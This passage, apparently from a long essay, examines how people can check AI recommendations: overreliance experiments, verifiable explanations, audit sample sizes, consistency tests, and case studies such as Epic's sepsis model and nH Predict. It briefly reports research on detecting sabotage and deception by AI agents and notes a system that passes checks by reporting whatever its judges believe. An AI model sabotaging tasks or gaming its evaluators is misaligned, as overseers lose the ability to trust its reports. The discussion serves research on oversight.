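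An emergency doctor with 20 minutes per patient won't have time to write down a separate diagnosis before every alert, and if the software insists, she may type anything just to dismiss the box. Prompts that remind doctors to question the advice take less time. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prompt in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. But if a prompt appears with every recommendation, most of the warnings will be about good recommendations.

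### Expertise, task or format

Putting these studies on the same scale makes it easier to see why they conflict. The table below shows how much each explanation changed the share of recommendations that people followed, compared with a bare or very short answer. A good explanation would have a plus in the first column of figures and a minus in the second.

| Explanation and readers | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
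|---|---|---|
| Heat map, laypeople (Xu and colleagues) | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Similar photographs, laypeople (Xu and colleagues) | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Language model's paragraph, laypeople (Xu and colleagues) | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Arguments for the answer, school graduates (Palod and colleagues) | +13.6 | +3.8 |
| Full reasoning, school graduates (Palod and colleagues) | +14.6 | −0.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) | +0.7 | −0.2 |
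| List of five diagnoses, radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) | −2.4 | +49.4 |
| Arguments for and against, school graduates (Palod and colleagues) | +7.3 | −7.3 |

(For Xu and colleagues, the figures come from changes in accuracy. With only two possible answers, anyone who is wrong when the AI is wrong has given the same answer as the AI.)

The format of an explanation appears to matter a great deal. In two very different experiments, showing people a model's own reasoning barely changed how often they accepted wrong answers. But a defence that one model wrote for another model's answer made people accept more wrong answers in both studies that tested it. This may be because reasoning that leads to a wrong answer sometimes contains a visible mistake, whereas a model that has to defend a given answer will leave out whatever doesn't fit. That explanation is a guess based on four comparisons,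 two of which had only 25 people per group. The reasoning need not be faithful for it to hold, since a visible mistake can warn readers even if it did not cause the answer.

Expertise probably matters too. The best-known evidence, the contrast between laypeople and physicians, is the weakest because the physicians had a much harder task. The mammography experiment is more convincing because readers with different amounts of experience graded the same images. Palod and colleagues also asked people how well they knew each question. People who could not solve it were more accurate with two-sided arguments than with the bare answer (56.7% against 46.7%), while those who said they knew the solution were less accurate (61.5% against 80.0%). The second group was small, but it makes sense that explanations would mainly distract someone who can simply check the answer.

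Whether an explanation contains any sign of an error depends on the task. A reader can catch the error only if there is a sign and the reader knows enough to recognise it. A nurse who remembers the laboratory's figure might spot the mistyped potassium level in an alert's list of reasons, but she could not find a target error there. Most of the experiments do not separate wrong recommendations by cause, so a single overreliance figure may combine errors that a careful reader could have caught with errors that nobody could.

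To settle the question, an experiment would need to give novices and experts the same wrong recommendations and randomly vary only the explanation. Xu and colleagues kept the advice the same across explanation formats but gave laypeople and physicians different tasks, while Spitzer and colleagues gave everyone the same patients but used advice that changed with the format.

### When errors are rare

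Wrong advice was common in all of these experiments, making up about a sixth of the predictions shown to laypeople in the dermatology study, 30% of the mammography suggestions and half of the exam answers. Researchers include this many errors to keep the experiments short. If a system were wrong 1% of the time, a participant would have to judge about 200 photographs to see two errors, instead of about 12 at the dermatology study's error rate.

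A system that hospitals would want to use should be wrong much less often, and the same behaviour then has very different results. Take the two-sided arguments, which had the best record with wrong answers. People rejected 53.1% of the wrong answers and 32.3% of the right ones. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 recommendations if those rates stayed the same:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Rejections that are justified |
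|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 266 of 500 | 162 of 500 | 62% |
| 10% | 53 of 100 | 291 of 900 | 15% |
| 1% | 5 of 10 | 320 of 990 | 1.6% |

In the bottom row, a user who overrules the system whenever the explanation seems unconvincing makes 320 mistakes to prevent five, while someone who accepted everything would make ten. The user would therefore be right to become less suspicious, but as she rejects fewer recommendations, she will also catch fewer of the errors. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong and participants earn money for spotting it probably overestimates how many errors a busy nurse would catch after months of good alerts.

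Rare errors can be worth looking for, because one of the ten might kill a patient. But a doubtful user should use the explanation to decide which recommendations to check, rather than which to overrule. If each check is quick and reliable, the 320 false alarms waste only some time, and the user catches five errors without introducing new ones.

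## Checking a recommendation without understanding it

Verifying a recommendation means establishing whether it is right by some route other than trusting the system. This often requires no knowledge of how the system works, but only some recommendations can be checked quickly and reliably. If the invented hospital tool raises an alert because a patient's potassium is 7.1, a nurse can compare that figure with the laboratory's report in a few seconds, but she has nowhere to look up whether the patient's risk is really 23%.

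### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves individual decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If software reports only that a route to the exit exists, people must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the route, they can check whether the line crosses a wall. How the software found the route makes no difference to this check, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision.

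Even an inaccurate system can be useful if people can easily verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let people recognise every correct answer. People who are right 80% of the time without help can accept those answers and classify the other images themselves, which raises their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Fok and Weld also compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanations were mostly lists of influential features and did not allow this. Of these, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three, people did just as well with only the prediction and the system's confidence. The match between verification and better performance is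 impressive, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification.

Verification can also be one-sided. A line that crosses a wall proves only that this route fails, and another might exist. Quotations from Mrs Jones's record can show that she takes warfarin, but not that the rest of the record contains nothing important.

Rayid Ghani, a machine learning professor, takes almost the opposite view in the Built In article *AI Makes Decisions We Don't Understand. That's a Problem*. He thinks explanations matter most when people can't verify the output, as with predictions of who will be unemployed long term. If a hospital learned that its model relied heavily on the day of the week patients were admitted, it would know to investigate. The two positions are compatible because they concern different decisions. The reliance on weekday is a good reason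 to distrust the whole model, but a nurse can't use it to judge whether tonight's alert is wrong. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can help with debugging and audits.

### When checking is worth the effort

People don't always check a recommendation, even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the answer unchecked. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, and when it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

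On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route drawn in accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit. The route made no clear difference on smaller mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on the medium ones too. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the drawn route but helped no more than giving no explanation, presumably because following them took so much effort. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced overreliance.

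In one version the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject advice they know to be wrong. Designers could rarely use this method, though, because software that can mark its errors so precisely could usually avoid making them.

When errors are rare, checking every alert can take more time than it saves. Suppose a check takes a nurse one minute and always exposes a wrong alert, and acting on a wrong alert wastes an hour. Checking then saves time only if more than one alert in 60 is wrong. If 1% are wrong, the nurse spends 100 minutes checking 100 alerts to save 60 minutes. A 30-second check would save time at that error rate, because checking 100 alerts would take only 50 minutes. A faster check may therefore do more good than another reminder to be careful.

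### Showing people the evidence

Several studies from 2026 can be used to test both accounts on more realistic tasks. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI system's verdict of true or false. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Adding a written explanation did not significantly change either figure.

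This gap is much wider than in most of the experiments with explanations. However, every participant had access to the documents, so we can't tell from the study how much the documents contributed. Choosing to do more research is also easier than identifying an error, and participants chose it for about a quarter of the right verdicts.

People seem much more likely to check a source when it is easy to open. In Warren's experiment, where the documents opened beside the claim, 64% of participants read or at least opened both for every claim. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of ordinary chatbots rarely clicked on references. ChatGPT had the highest rate of any system tested, at about 12%, and users were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway. The comparison is inexact because Warren's participants were doing a fact-checking exercise.

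People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested showing short quotations from sources, which would reduce the effort further. But a quotation can mislead by leaving out the next sentence. One claim in Warren's experiment, that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, came from a shortened quotation. The original passage said this could be true of a badly placed windmill, but one on a good site could repay the energy within three years. A reader needs the surrounding text to discover such an omission.

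In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of help, giving people more suggestions but no direct way to check them. For the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. Accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had wrong, a gain that could easily be due to chance. About two thirds of the overall gain therefore came from questions the model already had right.

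The researchers attribute this to overreliance. That may be too strong, because the suggestions didn't lower people's accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. However, they report that people tended to favour the model's first answer even when its second was correct. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, such as by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people often used them to avoid checking. Both observations fit the cost-benefit account.

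The team also had the model split each question into parts, about nine on average, and give people the parts it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that needed a search. It fell by 41.7 points on difficult science questions and did not change on questions about whether an AI system was behaving deceptively. Each figure rests on few questions, since the 122 came from eight collections. When a deception question involved a conversation about gardening, the model split it into questions about gardening and none about deception. Someone who checks every part can't easily notice that the most important one is missing.

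### Which recommendations have a check

What a person can verify depends mainly on where the right answer comes from, when it arrives and whether the recommendation affects it.

| Source of the right answer | Example | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A program that tests every step | A mathematical proof | Whether the proved statement is the intended one |
| Evidence a person can inspect | A dose quoted from a guideline | What the evidence omits |
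| An outcome within days | A weather forecast | How well the system handles events too rare to count |
| An outcome after years | A ten-year cancer risk | Whether the current version is as good as the one tested |
| An outcome that the recommendation changes | An alert that leads to treatment | What would have happened without the alert |
| An outcome recorded only for selected cases | Benefit files chosen for inspection | How many errors are in the unopened files |

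### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics has the strictest check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take 197 days. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, according to the mathematician James Maynard, nobody yet fully understands the proof. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the day after its release.

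Lean checks proofs with a small program called a kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four conditions for accepting the proof. The statement of the hypothesis had to be correct, the code had to compile without errors, the theorem it proved had to match that statement exactly, and the proof had to pass Lean's kernel and several other checkers.

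*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written checker went through the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but readers don't have to trust its report because dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got the same exported proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), there are formal proofs that two of the checkers cannot accept an incorrect argument.

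People still had to check that the statement was the intended one. A correct proof of a slightly different statement would be as misleading as a hospital tool that accurately predicts transfers to intensive care when it was meant to predict deterioration. This check was easy here because Mathlib already contained a short statement of the hypothesis, and experts had examined that statement.

A program can similarly check parts of a medical recommendation, such as whether a dose is below the permitted maximum or whether a quoted sentence appears in the patient's notes. But it cannot prove from axioms whether the patient will deteriorate in the next few days.

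### Scoring weather forecasts

Forecasters can't prove that it will rain, but they soon find out. Since one outcome says little about a probability, they average a score over many forecasts. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a common choice is the Brier score:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose the true chance of a heat record is 0.3. A forecaster who gives 0.3 averages 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. One who gives 0.5 averages 0.25, and one who gives 0 averages 0.30. Giving the true probability produces the best average score, and a score with this property is called proper.

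For a quantity such as temperature, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *x*, *y* is the temperature that occurred, and the bracket equals 1 if *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold.

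*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) used these scores to compare two AI models with the physics-based system of the European weather centre, ECMWF. Each system produces an ensemble, a set of possible futures used to calculate probabilities. The study covered temperatures over land in 2022 and counted a record whenever a place exceeded its 1979–2017 maximum for that month and hour.

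| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member of the ensemble | Records that occurred for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | (baseline) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| The same, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

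(The ranges cover forecasts made up to five days ahead.)

Counting missed records is not enough to judge a forecaster, because one who predicted a record every day would miss none. The corrected physics forecasts missed as few records as the AI models did, but only by predicting about 39% more records than occurred.

Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that AI models were worse than physics-based ones at forecasting record heat. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study's use of single forecasts instead of ensembles, because AI models that make single forecasts learn to predict an average. If 30°C and 40°C are equally likely, such a model will forecast 35°C and always miss the 40°C day. A single physics simulation may forecast 40°C, but it may also do so on days when the temperature stays at 30°C. Looking only at days when a record occurred leaves out those false alarms.

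*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also studied single forecasts but scored them by the accuracy they could reach after an ideal statistical correction. The AI models scored better than the physics-based models on record-breaking events, including records for wind speed and air pressure. The older result still matters to anyone who gets one uncorrected number from a model trained to predict averages, which will tend to understate extremes.

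Meteorologists can settle such disputes by scoring forecasts because they get outcomes from thousands of places every day. They also have an advantage over hospitals because a forecast of rain doesn't affect whether it rains.

### Outcomes that arrive late, change or go missing

A prediction of cancer within ten years takes ten years to score, and by then the developers will probably have replaced the model. They can evaluate a new model on patients from ten years ago, but medical tests and treatments have changed since.

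A recommendation can also look wrong because it worked. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% risk of deteriorating under ordinary care. The hospital tool correctly gives each of them a score of 0.30, staff respond to the alerts, and only ten patients deteriorate. When predictions are compared with outcomes, the tool will seem to exaggerate the risk threefold. If the developers retrain it on these records without accounting for the treatment, it will give similar patients a score of 0.10, which is below the alert threshold of 0.20. The alerts will stop, and about 30 of the next 100 such patients will deteriorate.

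Acting on a wrong prediction can also make it look correct. Suppose a tool gives 100 patients no chance of survival, when 40 would live if treated. If their doctors withdraw treatment, all 100 die and the tool's predictions all appear correct.

To find out how good the predictions are, the hospital needs patients whose care the tool didn't affect. It could run the tool for a few months without showing anyone the scores, then compare them with what happened to the patients. To find out whether alerts help, it could introduce them on one ward after another in random order.

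Missing outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 files, and software selects 100 for inspection. Inspectors find false claims in 30 of them, but they can't tell how well the software chose because nobody has opened the other 900. If 2% of those contain false claims, the software has found 30 of the 48 files with false claims. If 30% do, it has found 30 of 300 and is no better than picking files at random.

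Inspectors could tell the two situations apart by opening 50 of the other files at random. They would expect to find one false claim in the first situation and 15 in the second. Retraining the software on inspected files alone would not help, because those files would not include the kinds it overlooks. Banks have the same problem with loans, because they never learn whether an applicant they rejected would have repaid.

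### How many recommendations to audit

When an expert can establish the right answer, but only slowly, the obvious approach is to check a random sample. If a fraction *e* of recommendations are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones contain no errors is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If 1% are wrong, 100 checks will miss every error 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. A clean result from 100 checks is therefore weak evidence that the system is better than that. For a 95% chance of including at least one error, the auditor needs

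*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 299

Reviewers can check a recommendation that contains an error and still miss it. If they recognise only 30% of the errors they see, each check exposes one with probability 0.003, and the number of checks required rises to ln 0.05 / ln 0.997 ≈ 998.

The same formula gives a probable upper limit on the error rate after a clean audit. If reviewers recognise every error and find none in 300 checks, the error rate is probably below about 1%. If they recognise only 30% of errors, the same result means the rate is probably below about 3.3%.

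Even 299 checks can take nearly seven months of one person's working time. The typical emergency patient's notes in Wisconsin would take nearly four hours to read, so a thorough audit of 299 such patients would take close to 1,200 hours.

Auditors can find errors with far fewer checks if they have some idea where the errors are. Suppose all the hospital tool's errors concern patients with kidney failure, who make up 5% of cases. If the overall error rate is 1%, then 20% of the recommendations for these patients are wrong, and checking the recommendations for 14 of these patients gives a 95% chance of finding an error. But someone must first suspect kidney failure, so it would be sensible to keep some checks random.

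The hospital can estimate what share of errors reviewers catch by mixing in recommendations it knows to be wrong. If reviewers catch 15 out of 50, the share is about 30%, though real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. For some errors the share may be close to zero. A reviewer who also treats a transfer to intensive care as the sign that a patient got worse will approve every recommendation affected by that target error, and a larger sample will not correct for this.

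### Consistency tests for systems better than their judges

Audits fail when nobody can recognise the right answer. For example, no grandmaster can reliably correct a chess program that is much stronger than any human. But even then, people can often tell that two of a system's answers can't both be right.

If the hospital tool puts Mrs Jones's risk of deteriorating at 20% within 24 hours and 15% within 48 hours, at least one figure must be wrong, because anyone who deteriorates within 24 hours has also done so within 48. In chess, swapping left and right on the board doesn't change who is winning if neither side can still castle. If a program gives White a 70% chance of winning in one position and 50% in its mirror image, at least one estimate is off by 10 percentage points or more, although the test can't show which. More generally, if two outputs should be equal but differ by *d*, at least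 one has an error of *d*/2 or more.

These tests don't require data on outcomes, and software can run millions of them. The loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues was essentially a consistency test. They did not need to know whether an applicant would repay, because adding a sentence about religion should not have changed the decision.

A system can pass every consistency test and still be wrong. A tool that gives every patient a risk of 10% is consistent, and so is one that accurately predicts something other than the intended outcome. Developers can also remove an inconsistency without removing the error. Averaging the chess program's two estimates would give both positions 60%, which is still wrong if White's true chance is 50%. The system in the diamond thought experiment could also pass by consistently reporting whatever its human judges would believe. So although failing a consistency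 test is strong evidence of a fault, passing one is much weaker evidence of accuracy.

### AI critics and shared mistakes

Another approach is to have a second AI system look for faults in the recommendation. This critic can read all of a patient's notes in the time a doctor takes to read one. Its objections are most useful when a person can check them. For example, if it reports that a recommended dose comes from a guideline withdrawn in March, a pharmacist can look up the guideline without having to trust the critic. If the critic reports no objections, the pharmacist learns much less, because it may have missed something.

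Xu, Dahmani and colleagues provide some evidence that AI can find things people miss. They had people and GPT-5-mini judge examples from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests for spotting sabotage by AI agents. The model was right 57.8% of the time and the people 42.2%. The people tended to notice signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at noticing sabotage hidden in routine operations. Together they could in principle catch more than either alone. However, on the three collections of deception problems, the model was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence could not be used to decide which cases to pass to a person.

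A critic also adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose the hospital tool and its critic each misjudge 5% of patients. Both will be wrong about one patient in 400 if their mistakes are independent, but about one in 40 if the critic repeats half of the tool's mistakes.

Different models sometimes make the same mistakes. In the medical test by Afolabi and colleagues, each of the three models followed a planted hint to a wrong answer at least 74% of the time, so any two of them must have given the same wrong answer at least 48% of the time. An outdated diagnosis in a patient's notes could mislead a model and its critic in the same way.

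Models can also share errors through their training data. Wessel and colleagues note that physics-based weather models have trouble with the stable layers of air that form near the ground at night. The AI models' errors had a weaker version of the same day-night pattern. The researchers suspect the pattern came from the training data, which physics-based models had helped to produce.

People's mistakes also overlap with those of AI. In the full set of questions used by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was wrong on 31.1%. On 49.9% of the questions, most of the people who answered were right. If the model's errors and people's errors had been unrelated, the majority would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of the questions, but this happened on only 8.9%, probably because many questions were hard for both. A perfect method of deciding when to overrule the model could therefore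 have gained at most 8.9 percentage points, and the best method the researchers tried gained 0.4.

The people who checked the Riemann proof reduced this risk by using checkers that other people had written separately. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to appear in another written in a different programming language. The kernel also differs from Claude because it follows fixed rules instead of patterns learned from text. A hospital can apply the same principle to the mistyped potassium level by using a ten-line program to compare the chart with the laboratory's database, which lists 4.1. A second language model that reads only the chart will find the same incorrect 7.1.

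## How errors in deployed systems were found

In the best-documented cases, people found errors in deployed systems by comparing scores with outcomes, comparing one group of people with another, or noticing that a decision contradicted something they already knew. People have seldom found errors in such systems by following the computation. In five well-known cases, from hospitals, insurance, welfare and war, the main obstacle was usually that an organisation kept a fairly simple method to itself or that nobody checked, and never the size of the computation. These cases may not be typical, because an error in a very large computation is less likely to become known.

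### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the health-records company Epic released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the simple version of the invented hospital tool. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, its coefficients were fixed. An expert could have read the formula if it had not been proprietary.

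Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known outside test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021. They compared stored scores with outcomes for about 38,000 hospital stays, which they could do without the formula. The model scored 0.63 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests.

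Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several causes, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so this was a shortcut much like the blood tests at 3 a.m. An alert that listed "antibiotics ordered" among its reasons might have made a doctor suspicious. But the larger problem was the patients whom the model missed, and explanations of alerts could not have revealed it because those patients triggered no alerts.

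Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, which makes it much harder to read than the first, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To make the results comparable, they set each system's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

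| Health system | Ranking measure | Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and the second scored higher at every site. Hospitals that switched got a better model but gave up a formula that someone could in principle have read.

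The thresholds show why each hospital has to run its own test. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the best score on the ranking measure, but four out of five flagged patients there did not have sepsis, because few of its patients develop it.

The last column also matters because the researchers, on Epic's advice, left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. If these patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Counting them this way may be too harsh, since some were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

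The comparison with the first version may be biased, because the second version was sending alerts during the test while the first ran silently. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, so an alert could look correct because of the orders it prompted. The effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels. The second version also did almost as well (0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

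Some hospitals kept using the first version after its failures were published. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five other Epic models and found that they performed worse, and varied more, than Epic had reported.

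### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with the greatest needs, and use commercial software to choose those patients. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that one widely used product underestimated the needs of Black patients. They did not name the product, but press reports identified its maker as Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth.

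The software's developers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost. Cost is easy to get from insurance claims, and care for sick people tends to cost more. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it. The software therefore gave them lower scores than equally ill white patients.

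The usual test would have missed this target error, because the software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues used the records of nearly 50,000 patients at one academic hospital to compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Without this gap, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those above that score instead of 17.7%.

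An explanation of one patient's score would have been useless here, and possibly misleading. It might have listed low past spending and few hospital visits, which were accurate and good reasons to predict low costs. Race could not have appeared because it was not an input. The important fact was that the score predicted cost, which can be stated in one sentence and applies to every patient.

The difficulty was therefore getting the scores and health records of the same people, which outside researchers can seldom do, rather than scale. Once the researchers had reported the problem, it was fairly easy to reduce. The company confirmed it in its own national data, and a version trained to predict a mixture of health and cost cut the bias by 84%.

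### Michigan's fraud system

MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency introduced in October 2013, shows that a simple system can do great harm. It searched for people who had claimed benefits while earning wages. Employers reported wages by quarter and claimants reported them by week, so the software spread each quarterly total evenly over the weeks.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports paying her $6,000 that quarter. The software divides this by 13 weeks and calculates that she earned $462 in each of the seven weeks for which she reported nothing.

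The agency then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking. If no answer arrived within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud. The person then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and the state collected the money by seizing wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when their refund did not arrive.

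Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem through appeals and a federal lawsuit in 2015, and the agency stopped the fully automatic findings that year. It later reviewed the old cases, and Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that about 85% of some 40,000 automatic findings were wrong. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 of these automatic findings. An employee had played some part in about 22,000 other findings, and 44% of those were wrong. Having a person involved seems to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still terrible for accusations of fraud. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

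This is the only one of the five cases in which an explanation of a single decision would almost certainly have shown the error. If the agency had written to the woman, "you reported $0 for this week, but we calculated $462 from your employer's quarterly report," she would have known exactly what was wrong and could have sent in her last payslip. The agency's rule was simple enough for a clerk to apply with a calculator, but the agency did not tell people how it had reached its suspicion.

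### nH Predict and the length of a nursing-home stay

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits to older and disabled Americans. Many hire naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, to manage care after a hospital stay. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to find similar people in a database of about six million past patients, then estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing home.

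Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the software in 2023, in articles reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. One article described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. nH Predict estimated that her stay would last 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes from that month recorded extreme pain and showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

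The estimate might have been accurate as an average for people like her and still been a bad reason to stop paying, because many patients need longer than the average. If five similar patients needed 10, 12, 15, 20 and 28 days, the average would be 17, and stopping payment at that point would be too early for two of them.

According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth did treat it as one. Internal documents set case managers a 2022 target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days, narrowed to less than 1% for 2023. The target applied to the combined stays of a manager's patients, so under the 2023 target, ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for at most 101. If one caught pneumonia and needed five extra days, the other nine would have to leave a combined four days early. Several former employees thought the software itself was useful and blamed the way the company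 applied it.

The lengths of past stays in the database may also be a poor guide to how much time patients need. Obermeyer told the reporters that length of stay is not a biological variable, because it depends on things like family support and whether people can afford to stay. If past patients left early because their money ran out, the software would predict that similar patients need less time. This would be the same kind of target error he had found in the care-management score. But nobody outside the company can tell how large the error is, because naviHealth has not published a study of the predictions' accuracy or disclosed exactly where its data came from.

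UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict software makes any decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians can deny coverage, and that they assess each patient against Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The company's care coordinators can approve care but not deny it. The company told STAT that the 1% target was one of several measures and did not apply to the care of individual patients.

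In both accounts, including the company's, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care. The prediction can therefore affect when a patient's coverage comes into question, even if every physician ignores it. The dispute is about whether it also affects the coverage decision. In Walter's case, a naviHealth physician cited the predicted 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer met the criteria, though this was in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and UnitedHealth was not her insurer.

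Six million patients is far too many to read about, but that was not what stopped people from challenging the predictions. A doctor could have learned a lot from a list of the 50 most similar patients and what happened to them after they went home. Hospital staff who asked for an explanation told the reporters that the usual answer was that the method was proprietary. Meanwhile, a training document told case managers to answer a nurse who thought a patient was not safe to leave by asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" The nurse could hardly reply without knowing who the other patients were. (The company says it routinely shares the software's findings with doctors and patients.)

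An explanation of one prediction would probably not have exposed the problem. "Similar patients stayed for 16.6 days" sounds reasonable, and no explanation of the software's output would mention the target in a case manager's performance goals. People found the bad decisions by looking at patients. In 2021, naviHealth employees complained internally that physicians were cutting off people who still needed intravenous antibiotics. Medicare's rules define that treatment as skilled care, so anyone who knew the rule and had the patient's chart could see the conflict.

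### What the appeals can and cannot measure

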